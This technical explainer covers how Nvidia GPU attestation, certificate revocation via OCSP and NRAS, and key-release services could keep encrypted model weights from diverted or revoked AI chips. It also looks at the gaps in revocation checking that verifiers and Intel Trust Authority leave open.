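# Attestation verifiers and key-release services as checkpoints for revoked AI chips

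## How a GPU proves its identity before it receives a model key

In remote attestation, a computer or chip sends a distant party a signed report of its identity and the software it runs. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which companies use to train and run large AI models, have supported it since the Hopper generation. A model's owner can use attestation to control where the model runs. The owner encrypts the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and ships the encrypted files without the key. A key-release service then gives the key only to a machine whose attestation meets the owner's conditions.

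One of those conditions can be that the GPU's certificate has not been revoked. Nvidia issues a certificate for each of these GPUs and can revoke it later. Revocation doesn't change the chip itself, so it has an effect only where someone checks for it and refuses something as a result. A key-release service is a natural place for that check. The chips of most interest here are diverted AI chips, which have reached a buyer or country that their export licence or sale terms did not allow. Nvidia cannot easily recover such a chip, but it can still revoke the certificate.

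Suppose a model owner lets a customer run its model on a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs in the customer's own data centre. The customer does not want to send its data to the model owner, as an ordinary cloud service would require, and the model owner does not want the customer to copy the weights. Nvidia published a reference architecture for this situation, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely*, and last updated it in June 2026. In its design, the weights are kept on the customer's premises, but the customer can never read them.

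### Signatures and certificates

A GPU proves its identity with digital signatures. It holds two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it never discloses and a public key that anyone may have. It uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a matching signature. The check fails if even one character of the message changes.

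A valid signature does not establish whose key produced it, so the checking party also needs a certificate. This is a short file in which an issuer, called a certificate authority, signs a public key together with a name, a serial number and validity dates. The checking party must then trust the issuer's key, which may have its own certificate from a higher authority. The chain ends in a root certificate, which is signed with its own key and proves nothing by itself, so the checking party must already have a copy from a source it trusts. Web browsers check the identity of websites in the same way.

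### What confidential computing protects

Encryption has long protected files on a disk and messages on a network, but a processor needs unencrypted data to compute. On an ordinary server, the administrator can read that data in memory, so in the example, the customer's staff could copy the weights as soon as the model loaded. Confidential computing prevents this by using hardware to keep a machine's owner and operator out of a protected area (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). On the CPU side, the protected area is a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key unique to that VM. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV.

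Nvidia's GPUs cannot provide this protection without such a CPU, because the weights reach the GPU through it. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the workings of Nvidia's largely closed system by intercepting the traffic between its software and the chip. In their account, the confidential VM holds the weights first, runs the driver that configures the GPU, and agrees with the GPU on the keys that protect the weights and other data on the PCIe bus between them. An attacker who gets into the VM therefore does not need to attack the GPU. Proof about the GPU alone would be of little use to the model owner, so the attestation has to cover the CPU side too.

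Gu and colleagues also tested how well the GPU shuts out the host. Their program simulated a hostile administrator and read all of the H100's 16-megabyte window of control registers, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned data and most of the rest returned errors. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned data. Nvidia publishes no full description of the registers, so outsiders cannot tell whether those fields matter. The researchers also found that the contents of commands between the driver and the GPU are encrypted, but most of the queue metadata is readable. Neither finding gives an administrator access to the weights. However, the researchers could not determine whether the path that Nvidia's closed CUDA software uses for the model's own computations is secure.

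The set-up for eight GPUs depends on their generation. For Hopper machines such as the one in the example, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode that assigns all eight GPUs to one confidential VM. It encrypts the traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the traffic among the GPUs, which runs over Nvidia's NVLink connections. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic as well. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* lists the H100, H200 and B200 for multi-GPU use and requires every GPU on a host to run in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s that did not yet support the multi-GPU mode, so they tested one GPU at a time. Each GPU has its own identity regardless of the mode, so the server in the example has eight identities to prove, and Nvidia could revoke one without revoking the other seven.

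### Five certificates from the chip to the root

When Nvidia manufactures a GPU, it burns a secret called the Device Identity Key into fuses on the silicon. The key is unique to that GPU and nobody can change it afterwards. Around it Nvidia builds a chain of five certificates, which Gu and colleagues extracted from a working system:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Function |
|---|---|---|
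| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking attestation reports; the Device Identity Key signs it |
| Device Identity | GPU | Identifies one physical GPU; Nvidia's Provisioner authority signs it |
| Provisioner | Nvidia driver | Connects the device to the Model Certificate |
| Model | Nvidia driver | Connects the Provisioner Certificate to the root |
| Root | Verifier's own copy | Signs itself; the starting point of trust |

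The GPU signs its attestation report with a separate attestation key, not the Device Identity Key. It derives the attestation key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware. (A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured code changes.) The Device Identity Key then signs a certificate for the attestation key, so anyone can trace the report back to the chip.

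New firmware gives the GPU a new attestation key but leaves the Device Identity Key and its certificate unchanged, so the holder of a revoked chip cannot escape revocation by reinstalling software. The Device Identity Certificate ("device certificate" from here on) is also the right certificate to revoke to block a single GPU. If Nvidia revoked the Provisioner or Model Certificate instead, it would break the certificate chain of every GPU under that certificate.

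The verifier, the program that checks all this, uses its own copy of the root certificate instead of taking one from the driver. The driver runs on the machine under examination, and a tampered driver could supply a false root with a false chain to match. The verifier checks the signatures from the device certificate upwards and queries Nvidia's status service to confirm that each certificate is still in force. It fetches the attestation report only after these checks. The report holds 64 measurement records and identifies the GPU's firmware and driver versions. The verifier downloads the reference values for those versions, which are known-good measurements that Nvidia publishes in signed files, and compares them with the report. If any measurement does not match, it determines that the GPU is not in the expected state.

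Every report also contains a nonce, a random number that the verifier generates for that request and the GPU includes in what it signs. This stops a customer from recording a healthy GPU's report, swapping in another GPU, and reusing the recording, because the verifier rejects a report that contains the wrong number. As Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334*, the nonce proves only that the device signed the report after the verifier created the number. The values inside the report may be older, for instance if the device measured its firmware when it started up, and the device's state may change a moment after it signs.

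### Attester, verifier and relying party

RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes an architecture for remote attestation. It names the parties that any such scheme needs. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to grant access. One use case in the document is almost identical to the one here. A manufacturer releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, to a device that has passed attestation. The manufacturer wants to protect the model from attackers, who may include its own customer.

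In the eight-GPU example, the attester is the confidential VM and its GPUs. The VM gathers the GPUs' reports and sends them on with its own. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate this arrangement with a large router whose main unit reports for all the cards in its slots. The relying party is the key-release service. The verifier may be a service Nvidia hosts, a program the model owner runs, or software inside the VM.

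Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and gets a result back. In the passport model, the attester sends the evidence to the verifier itself, collects a signed result and presents that result to the relying party. The passport model can delay the effect of a revocation because the attester may store a result and reuse it. A result from Tuesday morning could still unlock a key on Tuesday afternoon, after Nvidia has revoked the chip, unless the relying party requires a more recent one. In the background-check model, the relying party requests a result when it decides whether to release the key. This avoids the risk of a reused result, though the new result can still be out of date if the verifier uses old revocation data.

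The architecture also gives the verifier a policy for judging evidence and the relying party a separate policy for judging results. A result may be a bare pass or fail, or it may carry detailed claims that the relying party weighs for itself. Nvidia's format does both. *GPU Claims* lists an overall true-or-false result, the revocation status of the certificate chain, and an identifier for the individual GPU. Either the verifier or the relying party can therefore enforce revocation, but a revoked GPU could pass if the people running each one assume that the other checks the status.

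Birkholz and colleagues warn that proving a device is genuine and healthy does not amount to permission to use it. A company that attests laptops before they join its network wants to admit only its own, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The warning is especially relevant to diverted chips, because a diverted H100 is still genuine. Its certificate chain leads to Nvidia's root and its firmware matches the reference values. Unless Nvidia has revoked its certificate, or the key-release service keeps a list of the particular GPUs it will serve, attestation gives no reason to refuse it.

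### From encrypted weights to a released key

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps. Applied to the example, and with some of them combined, they run as follows:

1. The model owner builds and signs the software that will serve the model, encrypts the weights, and writes the release policy, the rules under which the key may go out.
2. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the operator of the server register reference values for the VM, the serving software and the state of the GPUs.
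3. The operator prepares the server, and Kubernetes, a common system for assigning programs to machines, starts the workload inside a measured confidential VM. The encrypted weights are at hand, but the VM cannot yet read them.
4. A program inside the VM asks the key-release service for the key.
5. A second program in the VM obtains a fresh nonce and collects evidence on the CPU, the GPUs, the VM and the workload.
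6. The key-release service has the evidence checked against the reference values, the certificates and the policy.
7. If everything passes, the service sends the key into the VM over a secure channel. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins to answer requests.

This is the background-check model, because the evidence goes to the key-release service first. Nvidia has a related architecture for plain virtual machines that uses the same approach without Kubernetes.

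Step 7 must protect the model key from the customer's own machine, which carries the messages between the VM and the key-release service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one way to do this. The protected program creates a single-use key pair and puts the public key in its signed attestation document. The key-release service checks the document and encrypts the model key with that public key. Only the attested program can decrypt the reply, even if someone else intercepts it.

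Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides authority among several parties. The model owner (Nvidia's term is "model provider") defines the approved software and the conditions of release, and has no access to the customer's data. The data owner decides which data goes into the model and what happens to the output. The platform operator runs the server, the network and the storage. It gets neither weights nor keys, but it can shut the workload down or cut its connection, and confidential computing cannot prevent either. In the example, the customer is both the data owner and the platform operator. The key-release authority keeps the reference values, the verifier's policy and the release policy, and everyone trusts it to apply them correctly. Nvidia lists a compromised administrator at this authority among the threats that the design does not stop, together with physical attacks on the hardware.

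According to Nvidia's *Primary Roles*, the model owner operates the verifier and the key-release service or contracts somebody else to do so, which formally gives the model owner control of the checkpoint. These lists of roles omit Nvidia's role as the certificate issuer, although the whole proof depends on its root certificate. In RFC 9334's terms, Nvidia is an endorser, a manufacturer that vouches for its devices. An endorser doesn't decide whether to release a particular key, but it can withdraw its endorsement.

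### What a revocation status means

To revoke a certificate is to declare it invalid before its expiry date. The file does not change and its signature still checks out, so anyone who relies on it has to ask the issuer whether it has been revoked. The standard way to ask is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the client sends a request that identifies the certificate and a server called a responder returns a signed answer. Nvidia runs an OCSP service for its own certificates. The protocol allows three answers, which *RFC 6960* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013) defines more narrowly than their names suggest.

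An OCSP answer of "good" means, at a minimum, that no currently valid certificate with the requested serial number is revoked. The authority may never have issued such a certificate, so a responder that only keeps a list of revoked serial numbers could truthfully answer "good" for a made-up number. This is harmless as long as the verifier also checks the signatures in the certificate chain, which establish that Nvidia issued the certificate. A key-release service that looked up serial numbers but skipped the signatures would be easy to fool with a forged certificate.

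"Revoked" can mean that a certificate has been permanently withdrawn or temporarily suspended. For a suspension, the standard gives the reason "certificateHold". A responder may also return "revoked" for a certificate that the authority has no record of issuing. It must then give "certificateHold" as the reason and 1 January 1970 as the revocation date, so a client that checks the date can tell a suspended GPU from a serial number that was never issued.

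"Unknown" means that the responder has no status information for the certificate, usually because another authority issued it. This answer doesn't show whether the device can be trusted, so the client may try another source, such as a published list of revoked certificates.

The responder may also send an error message, for example when it is temporarily unable to reply. Error messages are unsigned, so someone who controls the network between client and responder can fake an error, though not a "good" response. How a key-release service handles the lack of a usable answer is therefore a security decision. In the protocol as Santesson and colleagues describe it, a client suspends acceptance of the certificate until the responder answers.

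A responder may prepare signed answers in advance, so each one includes the latest time at which the responder knew the status to be correct. The standard requires clients to accept only a "sufficiently recent" answer but lets them decide how recent that is. The nonce in the GPU's attestation report shows only that the report is new, and a new report can arrive with a "good" answer that predates the revocation.

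Suppose Nvidia revokes the device certificate of one of the eight GPUs. The GPU still starts up, derives its attestation key and signs its reports, and every signature in its chain is still valid. Only the certificate status returned by Nvidia's responder has changed. The verifier may fail the GPU because of that status, since Nvidia says its verifier rejects "revoked collateral", though it doesn't specify which certificates the phrase covers. Or the verifier may report the status and leave the key-release service to withhold the key. It is also possible that neither one checks the status.

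## Reading a GPU's revocation status from Nvidia's services

When Nvidia revokes one of the eight GPUs in the example, the model owner's verifier detects the revocation only when it next checks the GPU's status. The verifier can query Nvidia directly, use a verifier that Nvidia hosts, or read a stored copy of an earlier response.

In its licence terms for confidential computing, Nvidia (2026) defines three online services:

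- The OCSP service states whether a certificate that Nvidia issued is valid, revoked or unknown.
- The RIM service publishes the reference values for firmware and drivers. RIM stands for Reference Integrity Manifest, Nvidia's name for the signed files that contain them.
- The Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is the hosted verifier. It receives a GPU's evidence, compares it with the reference values and returns a signed report of pass or fail.

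Only the OCSP service supplies revocation data. Both NRAS and a verifier that the model owner runs query it while checking a GPU.

According to Nvidia's *Releases* page, the OCSP service launched on 29 July 2023 with coverage of the H100. In August 2024 Nvidia added the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs inside a server. These chips have their own certificates, so a verifier that checks the whole machine in the example has to check more than eight devices. The page does not mention the Blackwell generation, but Intel (2026) published a sample result that includes a status for each of two Blackwell GPUs.

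### What a status query contains

A status query identifies a certificate by a hash of the issuer's name, a hash of the issuer's public key and the certificate's serial number. The verifier can add a nonce. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, the response contains the status, the period for which the response is valid and the responder's signature.

The OCSP nonce is separate from the nonce in the GPU's attestation report. It shows that the responder signed its answer after the verifier asked, so an attacker cannot combine a new report from a revoked GPU with an old "good" answer.

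Nvidia's documentation includes a sample revocation-status response, dated 11 September 2024, that is valid for 24 hours. A verifier that reuses stored responses with that lifetime could accept a certificate for up to a day after Nvidia revoked it. The sample is for a certificate covering H100 reference values, though, so responses about the GPUs themselves may have a different lifetime.

The accompanying sample command is a poor template for a key-release service because it makes OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography program, leave out the nonce and skip checking the responder's signature. A service that copied the command would accept a forged "good" status from anyone who could tamper with the connection. The command uses an encrypted HTTPS address, which makes tampering harder.

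Nvidia's Attestation SDK, a software library for building verifiers, has stricter defaults. It requires a status of "good" and a matching OCSP nonce, according to Nvidia's *Evidence Policy*. Developers can turn off the nonce check to use stored responses, in which case Nvidia strongly recommends HTTPS as partial protection against replayed responses.

### Revoking a chip and revoking a software version

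A verifier checks three certificate chains for each GPU. One belongs to the GPU itself, and the other two belong to the files of reference values for the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The SDK's client queries the status of all three chains, according to Nvidia's *OCSP Client*.

Revocation has different effects on these chains. If Nvidia finds a serious flaw in one version of its driver, it can revoke the certificate behind the reference values for that version. Every GPU running that version will then fail attestation until its operator installs another one. The holder of a diverted chip can do this too, but new software does not help once Nvidia has revoked the chip's device certificate.

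Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for the Python version of the SDK tells anyone whose GPU certificate chain contains a revoked certificate to stop using "the current device or software" and obtain a replacement. If the revoked certificate belongs to a driver or VBIOS file, the guide tells the user to switch to an unrevoked version. The guide does not describe any mechanism that would stop the GPU from working.

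The GPU's chain also includes certificates that many GPUs share, and Nvidia reports one status for the whole chain, so a "revoked" status doesn't prove that Nvidia singled out this chip. If all eight GPUs in the example changed to "revoked" at once, the model owner should suspect a problem with a shared certificate before concluding that Nvidia had acted against the customer.

Nvidia also uses revocation for a routine purpose unrelated to distrust. It places a certificate hold, a reversible form of revocation, on the reference values for pre-release drivers. Until December 2024, NRAS passed GPUs running these drivers. According to Nvidia's *Releases* page for NRAS, the service now refuses them unless the client's request includes a header that allows holds.

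It is unclear whether this permission would also admit a GPU whose own certificate is on hold. The release note covers only the certificates for reference values, and Nvidia limits the equivalent option in its command-line verifier to those certificates. But Nvidia describes the SDK setting more broadly, as "whether to allow certificate hold revocations". A model owner who turned it on to try an early driver might also let in a GPU whose certificate is on hold.

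### Why expiry does not remove a chip

A verifier that never checks for revocation cannot rely on expiry to eventually reject an Nvidia GPU's certificate, as it could with most certificates. A website's certificate, for example, lasts for months.

In Intel's sample result, the GPU's certificate chain expires at 23:59:59 on 31 December 9999. RFC 5280, the IETF's 2008 standard for internet certificates, reserves this value for certificates with no well-defined expiry date. In the same result, the certificates for the driver and VBIOS reference values expire in December and October 2027, respectively.

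This makes sense for a key that Nvidia burns into silicon, because a hospital or bank would not want its GPUs to fail attestation on a date fixed at the factory. But it means a diverted H100 will still have an unexpired certificate in 2040. Expiring reference values will not exclude it either, as long as Nvidia supports the GPU model and the holder installs current software. A verifier that doesn't check revocation status will therefore accept the GPU for as long as the chip works.

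### How NRAS reports a revoked GPU

When one request covers several GPUs, NRAS returns an overall result together with a separate set of claims for each GPU, as Nvidia's *Introduction* to the format explains. A claim is one named statement in the signed result, such as the driver version. In version 3 of the format, Nvidia lists six fields for each of the three certificate chains:

| Field | Values | What the relying party learns |
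|---|---|---|
| Certificate status | valid, expired, invalid, revoked | The verifier's judgement of the chain; "invalid" includes unknown certificates |
| OCSP status | good, revoked, unknown | The responder's answer |
| OCSP nonce matches | true, false | Whether the responder produced the answer for this request |
| OCSP response valid | true, false | Whether the answer has a genuine signature from a trusted responder |
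| Revocation reason | a reason, or empty | Why Nvidia revoked the certificate |
| Expiration date | a date | When the certificate lapses |

Version 2 had a single true-or-false claim for the GPU's certificate chain. It covered revocation, expiry, the link to Nvidia's root and matching firmware, so a false value could mean that any of these checks had failed. A model owner who wants to treat a revoked GPU differently from a faulty one needs version 3, which NRAS has offered since April 2025.

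The troubleshooting guide for the Python SDK describes another outcome. It lists the error codes that NRAS returns "along with an empty claim", and three of them concern revocation:

- 5001: NRAS could not create the status request or could not communicate with the OCSP service.
- 5002: the OCSP service answered "revoked".
- 5003: the OCSP service answered "unknown".

On this account, a revoked GPU produces code 5002 and no claims, so the "revoked" value in the version 3 format would never appear. Other checks have the same conflict. For example, a mismatched nonce has an error code in the guide but a true-or-false claim in the format.

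At least part of the error table dates from after 2023, because it has a code for an unsupported switch architecture, and NRAS began to require a switch-architecture field in October 2024. It also has a code for an invalid claims version, which may date from April 2025, when NRAS began to support versions 2 and 3 side by side. But the table is undated, so Nvidia may have written its revocation entries before version 3 arrived. Nvidia says that version 3 replaces bundled claims with individual ones, which would suit a service that reports a revoked certificate as one failed check among many.

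The two accounts can also both be correct. If a client allows certificate holds, NRAS can pass a GPU with pre-release software and still mark the software's certificate as revoked, with the reason, while returning an error for every other revocation. The version 3 format also serves verifiers that use the SDK without NRAS, so some of its values may be meant for them. The October 2024 release notes mention "error tokens" that NRAS places under the label of an individual GPU. In the eight-GPU example, the result could be seven full sets of claims and one error.

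Nvidia's pages on claims, errors and releases contain no sample result for a revoked GPU, so they don't show which of these NRAS currently does. In a sample in Intel's documentation, NRAS returns full claims for two GPUs even though one of them fails. But that GPU fails because its measurements don't match, and the error table has no code for that problem, so the sample is consistent with either behavior. Somebody would have to submit evidence from a revoked GPU to find out.

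If a key-release service requires a "good" status for each of the eight GPUs it expects, it refuses a revoked GPU whether the revocation appears as a "revoked" status or as an error with empty claims. A service that refuses only when it finds the word "revoked" could miss the error.

The error numbering creates another risk. Web status codes that begin with 5 conventionally indicate a server fault, and programs often retry when they receive one. Nvidia's 5000 series includes server faults, such as an internal server error and a failed download of reference values, but it also includes 5002, which is a definite answer about the GPU. A client that treated the whole series as an outage would keep retrying the check on a revoked GPU. If its operator had also configured it to release keys during outages, it would release the key to that GPU.

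Nvidia's *Return Codes* assigns the SDK's codes 200 to 299 to OCSP errors and 700 to 800 to NRAS errors. It describes one of the NRAS codes only as an error that occurred when calling the service, so an operator who logged only that code could not tell a revoked chip from a network failure.

### Where each kind of verifier gets the status

A model owner can avoid sending evidence to NRAS by running a verifier of its own. It still relies on Nvidia for the revocation status, because only Nvidia knows which of its certificates it has revoked:

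| Arrangement | Who compares the evidence | Source of the revocation status |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted verification | Nvidia, through NRAS | Nvidia's OCSP service, which NRAS queries |
| Local verification | The model owner or its contractor | Nvidia's OCSP service, which the local verifier queries |
| Trust Outpost | Software at the customer's or operator's site | A stored copy of Nvidia's OCSP data |

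A local verifier compares measurements itself instead of leaving the comparison to Nvidia. It still fetches reference values from the RIM service and statuses from the OCSP service, according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, can use either NRAS or a local verifier, and the status comes from Nvidia in both cases. A local verifier can therefore keep working if NRAS fails, but not for long if the OCSP service fails.

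Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for all versions of the SDK says that if a network fault persists after retries, the verifier aborts the verification and returns an error code rather than assuming that the certificate is good. This is safe behaviour for the verifier, but the key-release service still has to treat the error as a refusal.

Some data centres have no internet connection, perhaps for national security reasons. Nvidia offers them Trust Outpost, software that stores RIM and OCSP data on the premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for isolated systems, sites with strict rules on where data may go, and very large deployments. An organisation needs an agreement with Nvidia to get it.

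A stored answer cannot contain the nonce of a later request, so a verifier that relies on stored answers has to give up the nonce check. It will also miss new revocations until the store is updated. An isolated site has no permanent connection, so someone has to bring the update in. The SDK can keep a smaller store of its own, with a lifetime that the developer sets in seconds, so a local verifier with a working connection may also be using old answers.

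Even hosted verification does not guarantee a fresh OCSP answer. The NRAS release notes for February 2025 list fixes to "regular cache invalidation", so the service was storing some data, although Nvidia doesn't say whether this included OCSP answers. The version 3 claims are a better guide to whether an answer is fresh than the choice of verifier. In Intel's sample, the OCSP nonce matches for every chain, which indicates that the responder produced each answer for that request.

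### Access to the services and the duty to pass on revocations

For the first two years, anyone could query these services without an account. Nvidia then announced in an advisory notice that all three would require an API key, a code that identifies the client, from 15 August 2025. The notice is inconsistent about what happens without a key. It says clients will need one for access, but also that requests without a valid key will be rate-limited, which implies that the services will still answer them.

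Later evidence supports the milder reading. Intel's June 2026 documentation warns that NRAS does not guarantee availability to clients without a key and may slow their requests or interrupt the service. It strongly recommends a key for production use but doesn't say one is required.

On 5 August 2025, Nvidia changed the header in which clients send their keys to NRAS and the OCSP service. The change was incompatible with older clients, so users of Nvidia's nvTrust software needed version 2.6.2 or later.

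Rate limits matter for a checkpoint that refuses keys when it cannot obtain a status. A large customer might restart hundreds of servers after a power cut, and each would request a model key within a few minutes. If the verifier had no API key, or sent it in the old header, Nvidia might limit the status queries, and healthy GPUs would fail to get their models. The model owner might then be tempted to release keys without a status, which would let revoked GPUs get them too.

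Nvidia gives paying customers more assurance than free users. Developing a product with the attestation services is free under the current licence terms, last modified in September 2026, but commercial use requires an enterprise licence, which comes with a service level agreement. Nvidia (2025) offered the free research version "AS-IS" and excluded it from enterprise support.

The licence also covers companies that store Nvidia's answers and use them in a product for others, as a cloud provider might. Such a company must promptly give its users "accurate and complete information" about anything Nvidia revokes, and instructions for fixing any resulting security problem. It must publish how often it stores Nvidia's data and warn that Nvidia may update the data more often. It may not alter any answer it presents as Nvidia's.

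These duties have limits. The clause sets no deadline more specific than "promptly." It applies to the revocation of "any output" of Nvidia's confidential computing products, which fits withdrawn reference values more naturally than a single chip's certificate, although a "good" answer from the OCSP service is also an output. The company only has to inform its users, and the clause doesn't require it or the model owner to withhold a key from a revoked GPU.

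Under another term, a licensee may not prevent its users from getting the same services directly from Nvidia. A model owner who suspects that a cloud provider's stored data is out of date can therefore query Nvidia's OCSP service directly, provided it has the GPU's certificate.

### The grounds for revocation

Nvidia's certificate authority for devices is called Nvidia Device Identity Services. Its website has a section for certificate policies, where an authority normally explains when it will revoke a certificate, and lists a page for reporting a compromise. The reporting page fits the usual reason for revoking a device certificate, which is that somebody has extracted the private key and could use it to impersonate the device.

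The attestation services' documentation and the licence terms for confidential computing do not mention diversion or export violations as grounds for revoking a GPU, but they do not rule them out either. Nvidia's advice to obtain a replacement seems meant for an honest owner with a compromised device, not a smuggler.

The standard reasons for revocation do not cover diversion. RFC 5280 defines ten of them, numbered 0 to 10 with 7 unused:

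| Reason | Usual meaning | Fit with a diverted GPU |
|---|---|---|
| unspecified (0) | The authority gives no reason | Possible, but uninformative |
| keyCompromise (1) | Someone else may have the private key | Wrong unless someone has extracted the key |
| cACompromise (2) | Someone else may have the authority's key | Wrong; it concerns the issuer |
| affiliationChanged (3) | The holder's name or other details have changed | Poor; the certificate names a device, not its owner |
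| superseded (4) | A newer certificate replaces this one | Wrong; there is no replacement |
| cessationOfOperation (5) | The certificate is no longer needed | Wrong; the GPU is still in use |
| certificateHold (6) | The authority has suspended the certificate | Possible during an investigation |
| removeFromCRL (8) | The authority has lifted a hold, or the certificate has expired | Wrong; it removes an entry from a revocation list |
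| privilegeWithdrawn (9) | The holder has lost a privilege that the certificate granted | The closest match |
| aACompromise (10) | Someone else may have the key of an authority that certifies attributes | Wrong; it concerns another kind of issuer |

Manuals for ordinary network products describe the common reasons for revocation in similar terms. Extreme Networks' *Enabling Certificate Revocation Checking*, a manual for network switches, gives the examples of a compromised user, a compromised authority and a newer certificate. All three concern whether the certificate still identifies its holder correctly. A diverted GPU still has the correct key and identity, but an unauthorized party has it.

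The revocation reason "privilegeWithdrawn" comes closest to fitting a diverted chip because it concerns what the holder may do. It is still an awkward fit, since Nvidia's device certificate identifies a chip and grants no right to own or use it. "keyCompromise" would mislead verifiers into thinking that the GPU's reports might be forged, when a diverted chip's reports are genuine.

The version 3 claims have a field for the reason, so NRAS could pass any of these codes to a model owner. OCSP also lets a responder omit the reason. Either way, the model owner would not learn that Nvidia had revoked the chip because of diversion unless Nvidia said so separately. This doesn't matter to an owner who refuses every revoked GPU, but an owner who wants to refuse diverted chips and make allowances for an honest customer with a compromised chip cannot distinguish the two cases by revocation status alone.

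### Whether Nvidia has revoked any GPU

Nvidia's troubleshooting guides and its release notes for NRAS and the OCSP service record no case of Nvidia revoking an individual GPU's certificate. The only regular use of revocation they describe is the hold on reference values for pre-release drivers. No documented example therefore shows how quickly a GPU's revocation reaches verifiers, what reason Nvidia gives, or whether it would restore a certificate revoked by mistake.

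Reports of GPUs failing attestation are not evidence of revocation. Nvidia issued an advisory about Hopper GPUs that failed after a memory repair. Diagnostics run before a product return had programmed fuses on the chip to permanently disable faulty memory channels. This changed the measurements, and drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values as legitimate. The GPUs were sound, and their certificates did not cause the failure.

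The lack of a recorded case is also only weak evidence that Nvidia has never revoked a GPU. Release notes describe software changes, and Nvidia would have little reason to list individual chips in them. Outsiders cannot get a list from the OCSP service either, because it only gives the status of certificates they can already identify. The owner of a thousand GPUs could check their own, but could not find out how many others Nvidia has revoked.

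## Choosing who verifies the GPU and who holds the key

To deny a GPU a model key through revocation, someone must revoke the GPU's certificate, someone must report that status when the GPU requests the key, and someone must refuse the request because of it. Only Nvidia can revoke the certificate, because it runs the certificate authority. The model owner can do the other two steps itself, pay another company to do them, or leave them to the customer.

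A model owner that runs its own key-release service can refuse a GPU that Nvidia considers good or release a key to one that Nvidia has revoked, but it cannot change the status that Nvidia gives everyone else. If the owner hands the work to others, the main risk is that a step gets skipped. Some of the products below never report a GPU's revocation status, so the key-release service cannot use it to decide whether to release a key.

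### Nvidia's verifier or a private one

The simplest choice is to send the GPU evidence to NRAS, Nvidia's hosted verifier. Nvidia recommends it in the title of its guide, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The alternative is a local verifier, but if it ran as an ordinary program on the customer's server, the customer could alter it to report "good" for a revoked GPU. In *GPU Evidence Verification*, Nvidia therefore recommends running it only in a protected environment connected to the machine being checked or in a remote attestation service in a secure cloud.

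In the eight-GPU example, the local verifier could run inside the customer's confidential VM or on the model owner's servers. If it runs in the VM, the key-release service must check the VM's measurements before relying on the verifier's report about the GPUs. Otherwise the customer could start a VM with a doctored verifier.

The choice also affects what Nvidia learns. Under its licence terms, Nvidia may collect the client's IP address and the certificates that identify the GPU, and may use them to run the service, troubleshoot and maintain security. NRAS receives the GPU's full evidence, while a local verifier sends Nvidia only status queries and requests for reference values. If the model owner's server forwards the evidence, Nvidia sees that server's IP address rather than the customer's, so it might learn that a revoked chip is seeking attestation but not where the chip is. Nvidia can't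 tell from either kind of request whether the chip got a key.

### Intel Trust Authority

Intel Trust Authority is a hosted verifier for confidential VMs on Intel CPUs. It covers the CPU and the GPUs in one signed result, called a token. Intel calls this composite attestation:

1. A client program in the VM collects a signed report from the CPU and evidence from each GPU, for up to eight GPUs in one request.
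2. Intel checks the CPU report itself.
3. Intel forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS.
4. NRAS returns its own signed token. Intel checks the certificate behind that token and copies the GPU claims into the token it issues.

Intel thus confirms that the GPU claims came from NRAS but does not evaluate the GPUs itself. The limit of eight is just enough for the server in the example. But each entry in the request is for a GPU, so the model owner would have to check the NVSwitch chips another way.

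If NRAS is unavailable or times out, Intel returns an error and no token. Intel warns that the nonce may expire during a long delay and recommends that clients retry. As long as the key-release service requires a token, an outage doesn't help the holder of a revoked GPU, but it also prevents healthy servers that restart during the outage from loading their models.

Intel's optional local GPU verifier reduces this dependence on NRAS, though Nvidia still supplies the revocation status. Intel is still working on how this verifier handles errors and plans to match NRAS in later releases. Until then, a revoked GPU could get different results from NRAS and the local verifier.

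Adding a second brand of verifier doesn't remove the need to trust the chip makers. The security company CENSUS tested Intel Trust Authority and NRAS on early-access Google Cloud machines with H100 GPUs. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but CENSUS criticised firmware that outsiders cannot verify and a signing system that concentrates trust in the vendors.

### Why a token from Intel is not a pass

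Intel's customers can write policies, which are rules that test the claims about a machine. According to Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), Intel's service issues a token by default even if a policy fails or the request specifies no policy. The token lists the policies that matched and those that did not, and the relying party has to read both lists.

In Intel's sample token, two policies matched and two did not, and the GPU's measurements differ from the reference values. Such a token would still have a valid signature, so a key-release service that checked only the signature and the expiry time would release the model key to that machine.

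If an attestation request sets PolicyMustMatch to true, Intel issues a token only when all the specified policies match. The default is false. The program that sends the request controls this setting, and in the passport model that program runs on the customer's machine. The key-release service should therefore not rely on the setting being true.

The service should check that the model owner's own policy is among those the token lists as matched. Checking only for failed policies isn't enough, because Intel omits the list of unmatched policies when it would be empty, so a token from a request with no policies also shows no failures. Intel includes a hash of each matched policy, so the service can also detect whether somebody has edited the policy since the model owner approved it.

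Intel also applies a built-in default policy, but mainly to check that it can verify the evidence. Intel tells customers never to rely on that policy alone, because the policy does not evaluate whether the machine is trustworthy.

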